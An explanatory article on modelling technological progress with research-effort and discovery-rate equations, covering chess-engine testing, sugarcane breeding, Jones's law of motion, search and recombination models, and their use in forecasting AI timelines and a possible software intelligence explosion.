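# Simulating technological progress with models of research effort and discovery rates

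## What is being simulated, and the terms used

A simulation of technological progress is a set of equations, or a computer program, that generates possible paths of a technology over time. Its inputs are how much research people do and how fast that research turns into discoveries. Economists have used such models to study crop breeding and productivity growth. Since about 2020, forecasters have also used them to estimate when AI systems will reach given capabilities and how fast the systems will improve after that.

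The path usually tracks a single quantity, such as the yield of a crop, output per worker, or the computation a program needs for a fixed task. Most models represent inventions, such as a new sugarcane variety or a better training method, only by how often they arrive and how much each one improves that quantity.

### Extending a trend line and simulating the process behind it

The more common way to forecast a technology is to plot its past performance against time, fit a line and extend it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes this method, trend extrapolation, as the most widely used statistical forecasting technique and gives a successful example from chess. In the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line, correctly predicting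 that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The chess program Stockfish shows what such a line leaves out. Stockfish is free, open-source and developed by volunteers. Its developers state its strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts the score of a match between them. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points on version 16, Stockfish 18 up to 46 more, and Stockfish 19 up to 44. Extending that line predicts a gain of about 45 points for the next major release, which may well be right. But the line has no term for volunteers donating twice as much computer time, or for the developers running out of easy improvements. Another problem, a standard objection described in LessWrong's forum entry *Technological forecasting*, is that an exponential looks the same as the early part of a logistic curve, which later approaches a ceiling.

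A simulation represents the work that produces the gains. A Stockfish developer writes a change to the program and submits it to Fishtest, a system that uses volunteers' computers to play games between the current version and the changed one. The developers keep changes that do well. For Stockfish 15, they tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, and the new version was 36 points ahead of the old one. So about one change in 65 succeeded, and the average success added 0.18 points.

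Those two figures are enough for a very small simulation of 13,000 tests, each with a 1-in-65 chance of success and each success worth 0.18 points. A run gives about 36 points, but this isn't evidence for the model, because both figures come from the release it simulates. The model is useful because a forecaster can change its inputs. With 26,000 tests, it gives about 400 successes and 72 points, provided that the second 13,000 ideas are as good as the first and do not repeat them. If the developers tried their best ideas first, the gain will be smaller. The forecaster still has to guess how much smaller, but that is a specific quantity that other people can dispute or measure.

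But a simulation contains only what its builder put in, whereas a trend line averages over every cause of past progress, including causes that nobody identified. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) finds a visible jump in the program's efficiency at that point. A model in which every success adds 0.18 points cannot generate such a jump.

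For AI, the best-known trend line comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) begins with this line and lists what a simple extension of it misses. Slower growth in computing power and research staff could slow the trend, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier or harder than the one before. The speed-up from AI labour is the strongest reason to go beyond the trend line, because past data include so little of it. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), describes automation of AI research before 2025 as minimal.

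### The basic terms

The **technology level**, written A, is the quantity that research raises. For software it is often algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Two ways of measuring A can give growth figures that differ by more than a factor of two for the same software releases. According to the Stockfish project, a user who moves from version 14 to version 17 can analyse games at least 6 times faster at roughly the same quality, which implies that A rose at least sixfold. The rating gains over the same three releases, including the "up to 50" points of Stockfish 16, total at most 132 points. Erdil and colleagues use a conversion in which about 99 points correspond to a doubling of efficiency, which implies that A rose by a factor of at most about 2.5.

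**Research effort**, written I, is the input to research at a given time. Modellers measure it in researchers, spending or experiments, depending on the data. For Stockfish, the natural measure is the number of tests that volunteers' computers complete.

The **discovery rate** is the expected number of discoveries, or amount of progress, per unit of time. In the chess example it was 200 retained changes per release. It usually depends on effort and on how far the search has already gone. For example, Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, report that between 1929 and 1939 a sugarcane breeding station in Barbados needed about 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five commercial varieties from a new programme of deliberate crosses, and about 2,700 for each of the next nine. In the same decade its older programme, which used random crosses and dated from 1880,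 needed about 13,000 seedlings per success. Part of the difference between the programmes comes from the new one's better choice of parent plants. The rise from 1,800 to 2,700 within the new programme shows more clearly how a search gets harder as it proceeds. Models express the effect of effort and past progress on the discovery rate through a law of motion, an equation that gives the growth rate of A from the current A and I.

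A **parameter** is a number, such as the 1-in-65 success rate, that stays fixed during a run and sets how strongly one thing in the model affects another. **Calibration** means choosing parameter values so that the model agrees with known facts. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, calibrates a model of AI software by comparing how fast the software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. A model has to be tested on data that played no part in its calibration, because it was already fitted to the data that did. One such test is a hindcast, in which the modeller makes a forecast using only the data available at an earlier date and compares it with what followed. Many parameters in AI models have little data behind them. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the forecasters say that only some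 of their values rest on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

Modellers usually handle such guesses with **Monte Carlo simulation**. They give each uncertain input a range, draw values at random from the ranges, run the model, and repeat this many times to get a spread of trajectories instead of one. In the chess model, luck alone produces some spread. With the success rate fixed at 1 in 65, about two thirds of runs end with between 186 and 214 successes, or 33 to 39 points. If the forecaster knows only that the success rate for the next release is between 1 and 2 in 100, the expected gain ranges from 23 to 47 points. Uncertainty about the success rate matters more than luck here, although luck would matter far more in a field where a few rare discoveries account for most of the progress.

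A Monte Carlo spread also covers only what the modeller allowed to vary. Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters. He draws each from a stated range and plots 40 of the resulting trajectories. All 40 use the same equations, so their spread doesn't account for the possibility that the equations are wrong.

### Three shapes of trajectory

Doubling times, the successive periods over which A doubles, are a convenient way to describe a trajectory. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. If progress slows, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if growth is faster than exponential (forecasters often say "superexponential"), each takes less time. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in all three cases. Each later doubling takes a quarter longer than the one before in the slowing case, and a fifth less time in the accelerating case.

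| Shape | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Months to reach 32 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 | 98 |
| Exponential | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Faster than exponential | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 40 |

After two years the three technologies are at roughly 3.5, 4 and 5 times their starting levels, and noise in the data could easily hide the difference. After four years they are at about 9, 16 and 150 times their starting levels.

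"Slowing" here means that percentage growth is falling. A technology that gains the same absolute amount every year is slowing in this sense, although it never stops improving, and so is one that levels off at a ceiling. In the accelerating row, the doubling times add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings within five years. No real technology can do that, so the formula presumably stops applying at some point before month 60, and a model that produces this shape needs a limit from outside the formula.

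The choice of shape can determine a forecast. The AI Futures model has a parameter that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Kwa, writing for METR, says that changing this parameter could move the date at which AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter precisely, and he leaves it out of his own model.

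A simulation can produce a growth curve that nobody chose directly. *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)* describes a program in which a civilisation completes randomly generated research projects, and each finished project opens up new kinds of task or speeds up old ones. In most runs, progress was between exponential and faster than exponential. It sometimes stagnated, but only very early in a run. The programmer had tried only a handful of runs, and worried that the result depended on hasty assumptions about how the program generates projects.

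### Where the approach came from

Evenson and Kislev formalized the idea of research as a random search, drawing on George Stigler's economics of information and Richard Nelson's treatment of research and development, both from 1961. In their model, applied research draws samples from a distribution of possible techniques and keeps the best one, while basic research shifts the distribution. Without basic research, further trials eventually cost more than their expected return, and technology stagnates. With a steady flow of both kinds of research, technology in practice eventually improves at the pace of basic knowledge.

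In the 1990s, growth economists began modeling how whole economies produce ideas. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, a constant research effort yields a constant percentage growth rate. In 1995, Charles Jones proposed a more general law of motion that allows ideas to become harder to find as technology advances. Erdil and colleagues note that others have since applied it to particular technologies, including computing hardware, agriculture and medicine.

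AI forecasting had meanwhile developed separately from growth economics. Hans Moravec compared the processing power of computers with that of the human brain. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report kept the comparison with the brain but counted better algorithms as equivalent to extra computing power. Tom Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch, then combined the two traditions. As the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts, both use an equation from growth economics to turn research inputs into software progress, with AI systems supplying a growing part of those inputs.

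### The questions and the order of work

Forecasters use these models to estimate when a capability will arrive (timelines), how fast progress goes afterwards (takeoff), and whether progress is continuous or comes in jumps. The last question is easy to confuse with the question of speed. In the accelerating row of the table, the fifth doubling takes less than half as long as the first, yet the path has no jumps.

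A model that suits one question may not suit another. Kwa offers his METR model only for timelines, because it does not treat research taste (the skill of choosing good directions and experiments) separately from coding. Forethought assumes that AI research has been fully automated and asks whether better software alone would then make AI progress accelerate and keep accelerating while hardware stays fixed, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. *Modelling Continuous Progress* focuses on jumps. It has a parameter for how abruptly an AI system becomes able to improve itself, and when that parameter is infinite, the change happens in a single step. The programmer of the research-project simulation told a commenter that the model was too abstract to give a date, and hoped at most to learn which shapes of growth are likely.

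Whatever the question, the modeller first chooses a model: an equation that links effort to progress, a random search from which such an equation follows, a single breakthrough of unknown difficulty, or a program that works through projects one at a time. The next steps are to choose measures of effort and progress and to estimate the parameters from historical data. For AI, the modeller must also include computing power and automated researchers, both of which change the effort while the simulation runs. It makes sense only after these steps to run the model many times, find out which assumptions determine the result, and compare the simulated paths with what happened.

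## Writing the equation that links research effort to progress

Most simulations of AI progress use Jones's 1995 law of motion:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of the technology level A, the fraction by which it rises per unit of time.

On the right, I^λ is the contribution of research effort. If the duplication parameter λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If it is 0.75, a hundred times the effort gives only about 32 times the growth rate, because people working on the same problems at the same time partly repeat each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

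The factor A^(−β) makes progress harder as the technology advances. If the difficulty parameter β is 0.5, the same effort yields half the growth rate once A has quadrupled. β is usually positive because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of AI developers, who gained a good deal by removing duplicated text from their training data but can do that only once.

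The constant θ is the growth rate when A and I both equal 1, so its value depends on the units the modeller chooses for A and I.

Erdil and colleagues point out that older growth models are special cases of this equation. If β and λ are both zero, A grows at the rate θ whatever researchers do, which economists call exogenous growth. Romer's 1990 model has β = 0 and λ = 1, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. That prediction fits history badly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which estimates that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed about the same. Jones's version allows for this pattern because β is above zero.

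### Solving the equation when effort comes from outside

Multiplying both sides by A^β turns the left side into A^(β−1) dA/dt, which is the rate of change of A^β divided by β. Integrating from time 0 to time t gives

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ ∫ I^λ dt

So A^β rises in proportion to accumulated I^λ. If θ = 1 per year, β = 0.5, A starts at 1, and effort I stays at 1, then A equals (1 + 0.5t)², which is about 12 after five years and 36 after ten. A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls over time.

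Effort has to grow to keep the percentage growth rate of A constant. If I grows at a steady rate g, the accumulated term eventually grows at the rate λg and becomes much larger than the starting value A(0)^β. A^β then also grows at λg, so A grows at λg/β, which is r times g. The law of motion gives the same result more directly. If A grows at a constant rate, the right side of the law must be constant, so β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of I.

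Growth in A can take a long time to settle at this rate. The influence of the starting value fades at the rate λg, so with λ = 0.75 and effort growing at 4% a year, it takes about 23 years to halve. If effort doubles once and then grows as fast as before, growth in A jumps by a factor of 2^λ and then drifts back to its old rate, leaving A permanently 2^r times as high as it would have been.

### Could a century of progress fit in a decade?

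MacAskill and Moorhouse use the equation to ask whether AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. In their version, A is the productivity of the whole economy. They take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues, which makes r about 0.31. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, A then grows by 1.25% a year and rises about 3.5-fold in a century. They calculate that research effort would have to grow by a factor of 600 or more, or roughly double every year, to produce the same rise in a decade. In their conservative scenario for AI, research effort grows by a factor of ten million in the decade after AI systems match the combined research effort of humans.

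The figure of 600 is too low. It comes from a shortcut in which effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, enough to multiply the growth rate by ten, and then grows by 40% a year. But ten years of 40% growth multiply effort by 29, while a century of 4% growth multiplies it by 50, so the total should be above 1,000 even with the initial jump. Without the jump, the exact solution requires effort to grow about 2,700-fold over the ten years, or 120% a year. Doubling effort every year gives only about 81 years of progress.

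The conservative scenario also produces less progress when solved exactly than MacAskill and Moorhouse report. The value of A rises 33-fold, equal to 280 years of ordinary progress, rather than about 50-fold and more than 300 years. Their answer still holds by a wide margin, since a factor of 2,700 is about 3.4 orders of magnitude and the scenario has seven.

The answer is more sensitive to λ. If β falls with λ so that r stays the same, the scenario gives about 220 years of progress when λ is 0.5 and 86 when it is 0.25. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5. They also cite an argument that it would be closer to 1 for AI, because part of the apparent duplication among humans comes from a growing profession having to recruit less able people, and copies of an AI system don't get less able. But all this evidence comes from a period in which effort grew about 20-fold,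 and the calculation extends it to ten-million-fold growth.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different formula, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of research effort. This represents research in which some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so that extra researchers soon have little to do. Growth reaches about 13 times its present rate only at the end of the decade, so the whole decade adds up to about 70 years of progress, even though the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of research. The two concede that under this formula the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

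They also discuss drug trials, laboratory equipment and other things that thinking alone cannot speed up. They mainly reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so very fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. They add that abundant AI labour would design much better experiments. The second point seems stronger, because their A is economic productivity, and a theorem raises productivity only after somebody has built something with it, which usually takes equipment and testing.

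### Letting the technology supply its own research effort

In the century calculation, effort comes from outside the equation, so progress can speed up enormously although r is only 0.31. The value r = 1 becomes important when A itself determines how much research gets done. Suppose that A is the efficiency of AI software, and that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers. With suitable units, I = A, and the law of motion becomes

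(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, which means r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. In Tadepalli's explanation, each doubling of research effort then yields more than one doubling of the technology, which is more than enough to support the next doubling of effort.

Other works write the same condition differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds two feedback loops: the direct effect of existing technology on further discoveries (1 − β) and the effect that runs through AI labour (λ). Progress accelerates if the sum is above 1. Many economists write φ for 1 − β, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the condition as φ + λ > 1, provided that AI labour can easily replace other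 research inputs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes r for 1 + λ − β. This r is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, but the two numbers generally differ.

With A = 1 at the start and λ different from β, the solution is

A(t)^(β−λ) = 1 + (β−λ)θt

Keeping θ = 1 per year and β = 0.5, three values of λ give these formulas:

- For λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8), A = (1 + 0.1t)^10.
- For λ = 0.5 (r = 1), A = e^t.
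- For λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2), A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10.

| Years | λ = 0.4, r = 0.8 | λ = 0.5, r = 1 | λ = 0.6, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

After one year the three paths are still within about 10% of each other. Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. With r = 0.8, A rises 1,024-fold in ten years, compared with 36-fold when effort stays constant.

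Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. That is about 7% longer for λ = 0.4 and 7% shorter for λ = 0.6. In the earlier table of doubling times, the slowing case corresponds to β − λ = 0.32 and the accelerating case to β − λ = −0.32.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but the date of the divergence depends on the difference between λ and β. A becomes infinite after 1/((λ−β)θ) years, which is ten years in the example. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, r is again 1.2, but the divergence comes after a hundred years, so an estimate of r alone can't give a date. In that case A is about 169 after five years, not far from the 148 of plain exponential growth.

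Some AI researchers take the accelerating case seriously. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in the Forethought paper on a software intelligence explosion that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat a runaway research loop as plausible in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, citing work on economic growth models. As in the accelerating row of the earlier table, the formula has to stop applying before A becomes infinite.

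### Simulating the path in steps

Formulas like these exist only for simple cases. Once a model has several inputs that change together, the modeller usually has to move forward in small steps of time. For the example above, the program needs only a few lines:

```
theta, beta, lam = 1.0, 0.5, 0.6
A = 1.0
dt = 0.1                       # length of a step, in years
for step in range(50):         # 50 steps = 5 years
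    I = A                      # the technology supplies the effort
    growth = theta * A**(-beta) * I**lam
    A = A + A * growth * dt
```

The program calculates the growth rate at the start of each step and uses it for the whole step, so it underestimates growth that is speeding up. The exact value of A after five years is 1,024, but the program gives 534 with steps of a tenth of a year and 47 with steps of a whole year. At year ten, the exact answer is infinite, but the program gives about 7,900 with one-year steps. Because the numbers rise smoothly, a user who didn't know the formula might conclude that the model has no divergence.

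The exponential case has a milder version of the same problem. When λ = 0.5, the program gives 117 after five years with steps of a tenth of a year, while the exact value is 148. Halving the step and checking whether the answer changes will usually reveal the error. Near a divergence, it also helps to shorten the step as growth speeds up. If each step is just long enough for A to grow by 1%, the total time levels off at about 10.05 years, however many steps the program takes, so the run stops close to the true date.

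### Delays between one generation and the next

A large time step is an error only if research feeds back continuously. AI developers train a system, use it in their research, and later train its successor. If that cycle takes a year, each year's research uses the system that existed when the year began, which is what the program computes with one-year steps. In that case, 47 may be a better forecast for year five than 1,024.

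Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that if generation times have a minimum, A cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still accelerate. In the run with one-year steps, A doubles in the first year and more than triples in the tenth.

For a true divergence, generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord cites Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example of AI researchers whose speed doubles with every doubling of computing speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and the total is four years. Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely, because training runs and chip factories take time however clever the researchers are. If each generation improves A by a constant percentage,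 growth would then speed up until the cycle reaches its minimum length and continue as a fast exponential after that.

According to Ord, measuring a high r over some range of A is evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one, because divergence also depends on what happens at every higher level of A. Cunningham and colleagues also do not assume that λ and β stay constant, and they expect the feedback to weaken if a scarce input such as computing power or data limits research.

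### Ceilings

In Jones's equation, progress gets harder but never becomes impossible. A simple way to add a ceiling K on A is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/K). This factor is close to 1 while A is far below the ceiling and falls to zero as A approaches it. If growth would otherwise be exponential, the result is the logistic curve, which rises fastest when A is half of K.

With accelerating growth, the ceiling replaces the divergence with a very steep S-shaped curve. In the example with λ = 0.6 and with K set to one million, A is about 1,023 after five years, against 1,024 without a ceiling. The percentage growth rate peaks after about 6.8 years, when A is only one eleventh of the ceiling. A passes half of the ceiling at 7.5 years and 99% of it at 8.7 years. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher, the halfway point comes only about 15 months later. Raising the ceiling therefore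 lets the technology get much further but only slightly delays the steep part of the curve.

It also means that data from the first five years would be almost no help in locating the ceiling. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, try to estimate a ceiling from historical data. They add several logistic curves together, one for each wave of AI, so that a theoretical breakthrough can restart growth after the previous wave has levelled off. Fitting this to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950, they put the fastest point of the current wave at around 2024 and expect the wave to decline around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives. Such a fit is least reliable when the data stop before the turning point, and theirs end in 2023. Their count also measures activity, and AI systems may keep improving after their number stops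 accelerating.

The alternative is to estimate the ceiling from knowledge of the technology. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information available in training data, and progress levels off at whichever it reaches first. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the limit for AI software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its efficiency when AI systems take over AI research. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. A simulation that draws a value near the bottom of the range cannot produce ten years' worth of progress, however large r is. The range rests partly on interviews in which people guessed how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In the comments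 under the paper, the reply to one critic calls these estimates especially speculative and accepts that a much wider range would be fair.

### One number for all research

The law of motion treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same objection applies to setting I = A. With more efficient software, more copies of an AI system can run, but progress still depends on humans if none of the copies can do some necessary part of the research. Tadepalli therefore models the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from the efficiency with which it does them.

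Ord thinks the same simplification could make the forecast too low. If A measures only efficiency, the equation describes a growing population of equally capable AI researchers, and he calls the result a labour explosion. Developers could also use AI research to make the systems more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than running extra copies. He therefore treats the efficiency model as roughly a lower bound. That seems right if the first AI systems to replace human researchers can already do every part of the work, an assumption Tadepalli drops.

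## Deriving the discovery rate from random search and combination

In Jones's law of motion, the modeller supplies the value of the difficulty parameter β. Models of individual discoveries can show what determines that value and whether it is likely to stay constant as a technology advances.

Evenson and Kislev modelled research as random draws and based the model on the history of sugarcane breeding. Until breeders learned to make cane flower and reproduce sexually, they had little to choose from except near-identical plants and a few natural crosses. Random crossing greatly widened the range of plants they could test, and deliberate crossing later raised the average quality of those plants. In Barbados, the random-cross programme released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928. The deliberate-cross programme released 14 in its first decade.

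### How often a new draw sets a record

Suppose a researcher has tested n techniques and tests one more. If all n + 1 results are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. The new technique therefore sets a record with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records in n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5 for 100 draws and about 10 for 10,000.

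*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) uses a search model of this kind to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. Kortum's earlier paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), also contains the derivation. If an idea earns a patent only when it beats every earlier idea for the same product, the rate of patenting is proportional to current research divided by all past research. With constant effort, the twentieth year yields half as many patents as the tenth. If effort grows by 4.5% a year, or about sixfold in forty years, the total of past research eventually grows at the same rate and the flow of patents levels off.

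The record rule is too pessimistic for some kinds of research. At the rates that Evenson and Kislev report, the first five varieties from deliberate crosses took about 9,000 seedlings and the next nine took about 24,000. If a variety had to beat all its predecessors, the first batch would have produced about ten successes and the second only one or two. But a new variety can be worth releasing because it suits a particular soil, and breeders can choose better parents as they learn. Stockfish departs from the rule even further because each test changes the current program instead of drawing a new one from scratch. Its success rate was still about 1 in 65 over thousands of tests.

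### Fat tails give a constant β

The record rule gives the frequency of improvements but not their size, which depends on the upper tail of the distribution. With a Pareto tail of index k, the probability that a draw exceeds x is x^(−k), so a higher k means a thinner tail.

Let K be the number of draws so far (in the previous section, K was a ceiling). The best of them will typically be near the level that one draw in K exceeds. Setting x^(−k) equal to 1/K gives

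A = K^(1/k)

If each unit of research effort buys one draw per unit of time, K rises at the rate I. Differentiating A and replacing K with A^k gives

(dA/dt)/A = (1/k) A^(−k) I

This is Jones's law of motion with λ = 1, β = k and r = 1/k. With k = 4, each doubling of the technology level A requires accumulated research to grow sixteenfold. If effort grows by 4.5% a year, A eventually grows by about 1.1% a year.

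β stays constant because a Pareto tail has the same shape at every level. Given that a draw beats the current best, the probability that it is at least 20% better is 1.2^(−k), or 48% when k is 4, however advanced the technology already is. Kortum proves that no other distribution has this property. He also notes that econometric estimates of 1/k are generally below 0.1, which would put k above 10. Sixteen times the research would then raise A by a third at most. This is a much harsher figure than the r of 0.31 that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from Bloom and colleagues, but with parameters chosen to match such estimates, Kortum's model attributes only 10–20% of productivity growth to industrial research.

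The formula A = K^(1/k) also leaves out luck. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that for large K the best draw is distributed approximately as (K/ε)^(1/k), where ε is a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. A simulator can therefore draw a single ε to get the level at a given date instead of drawing a million techniques. With k = 4, 80% of runs end between 0.81 and 1.76 times K^(1/4). These differences largely average out across products in a whole economy, but a forecast for one technology should include them.

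### Thin tails give a rising β

Evenson and Kislev illustrate their model with an exponential distribution, whose tail is much thinner. If the average draw is 1, the expected best of n draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is also the expected number of records among those draws. This sum grows roughly as the natural logarithm of n, so a tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3 to the expected best, whether that was 5 or 50 before.

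The expected best of 100 draws is about 5.2. Doubling that takes 180 times as many draws, and doubling it again takes another factor of 32,000. In this case A is roughly ln K, and the growth rate is I e^(−A)/A. Jones's equation matches this only if β equals 1 + A, so β is 6 when A is 5 and 11 when A is 10. A modeller who estimated β from the early part of such a history and held it fixed would overestimate later progress.

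In Evenson and Kislev's model, basic research can prevent the slowdown by raising the floor of the distribution. If it raises the floor by 0.1 a year, the technology in use settles about 2.3 above the floor with one trial a year and about 3.9 above it with five. After that, it improves by 0.1 a year in both cases. Five times the applied research therefore produces a one-time gain of 1.6, equal to sixteen years of basic progress, but has no lasting effect on the rate of improvement. If a search has stopped because further trials cost more than they are expected to return, cheaper trials can make it worthwhile again.

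### Combining existing ideas

In the models so far, researchers draw from the same pool of techniques even when research effort increases. In Weitzman's (1998) *Recombinant Growth*, every new idea can be combined with others to produce further ideas, much as a research station crosses plant varieties to obtain new ones.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which a hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all raises the stock of ideas to 149, which makes 6,076 new pairs available. Growth looks roughly exponential for several rounds, but there are 1.6 million untested pairs after five rounds and 153 million after six. If a test costs $1 million, the 2020 output of the United States would pay for only 21 million of them.

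From then on, the capacity to test combinations limits progress, which is Weitzman's main point. If A is the number of ideas and 1% of tests still succeed, new ideas arrive in proportion to research effort. Dividing by A gives a law of motion with λ = 1 and β = 1. Growth is exponential if the research budget rises in proportion to A. But the success rate may not stay constant. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, or become infinite in finite time if they become easier to combine.

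In Weitzman's model, an idea is either useful or useless. Jones instead draws each combination's productivity from a distribution and assumes that people use only the best combination. A recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. If the distribution has an exponential tail, the best recipe's productivity, A, is about ln(2^N), or 0.69 × N. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion and doubles A. If each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients a year, A rises in proportion to accumulated research, which again gives β = 1. With a normal distribution, A grows only as the square root of N, and β is 2.

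The result depends on the tail of the distribution. In the table, which uses a standard version of each distribution, the typical best is the level exceeded by one draw in a hundred, or one in a hundred million.

| Upper tail | Typical best of 100 draws | Typical best of 100 million | Path of A if the number of draws grows by a steady percentage | Path of A if the number of ingredients does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
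| Pareto, k = 4 | 3.2 | 100 | exponential | faster than exponential |
| Lognormal | 10 | 274 | percentage growth falls slowly | faster than exponential |
| Exponential | 4.6 | 18 | linear | exponential |
| Normal | 2.3 | 5.6 | slower than linear | exponential |
| Gompertz | 1.7 | 3.0 | logarithmic | linear |

Steady growth through combination therefore needs a thin tail, but not as thin as that of the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans. The tail would be hard to identify from history, as the Pareto and lognormal rows show. Between a hundred and a hundred million draws, the Pareto value rises 32-fold and the lognormal value 27-fold. Another millionfold increase in draws would raise the Pareto value 32-fold again, but the lognormal value only about eightfold.

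### The cost of testing combinations

Jones's model requires researchers to find the best of an astronomical number of recipes. He argues that they can dismiss most combinations immediately, such as the "chicken ice cream" that the economist George Akerlof joked about. Chess grandmasters similarly find strong moves without examining every line of play. In the simplest version of the model, the number of record-setting recipes grows only as fast as the number of researchers, so the number of serious candidates per researcher stays constant.

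But a researcher has to recognise those candidates before studying them. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out, if every combination takes real resources to test, the number of tests can grow only exponentially, while Jones's result needs it to grow much faster. Progress from a thin tail then slows, as in the fourth column of the table. Even a filter that uses very few resources per recipe has this problem if it must look at each recipe separately, because adding twenty ingredients multiplies the number of recipes by about a million. The filter would have to rule out whole families of recipes at once, as a good theory can.

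Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl model researchers whose ability to search a set of combinations weakens as the set grows. Progress then slows but never stops. They doubt that AI can remove the limit permanently, since 266 ideas already have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. This is a strong argument against exhaustive search, but a weaker one against an AI system that learns which combinations to ignore. Even in their account, AI could speed up discovery for some time in fields with fewer combinations.

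The recipes model also treats the productivities of different recipes as independent, although two recipes that share most of their ingredients will often be similarly productive. Jones expects the result to hold if such similarities weaken quickly from one recipe to the next, but leaves the general case open.

Patent counts offer a partial test of the two models. With Kortum's Pareto tail, improvements are large in percentage terms, so a constant flow of them sustains steady growth. Each percentage improvement is smaller than the last under Jones's thin tails, so steady growth needs more and more of them. The number of patents granted to American inventors was about 40,000 in 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's version predicts. By 2019 it was 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Kortum set foreign patents aside because they mostly come from research done abroad.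 Jones includes them because a country's growth depends on all the ideas it uses, including foreign ones.

Jones's choice seems to explain productivity better, and the longer record favours his model, although changes in patent law may account for part of the rise. But his count of breakthrough patents, selected for novelty and influence by analysing patent texts, was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. This pattern fits neither a constant flow nor steady exponential growth.

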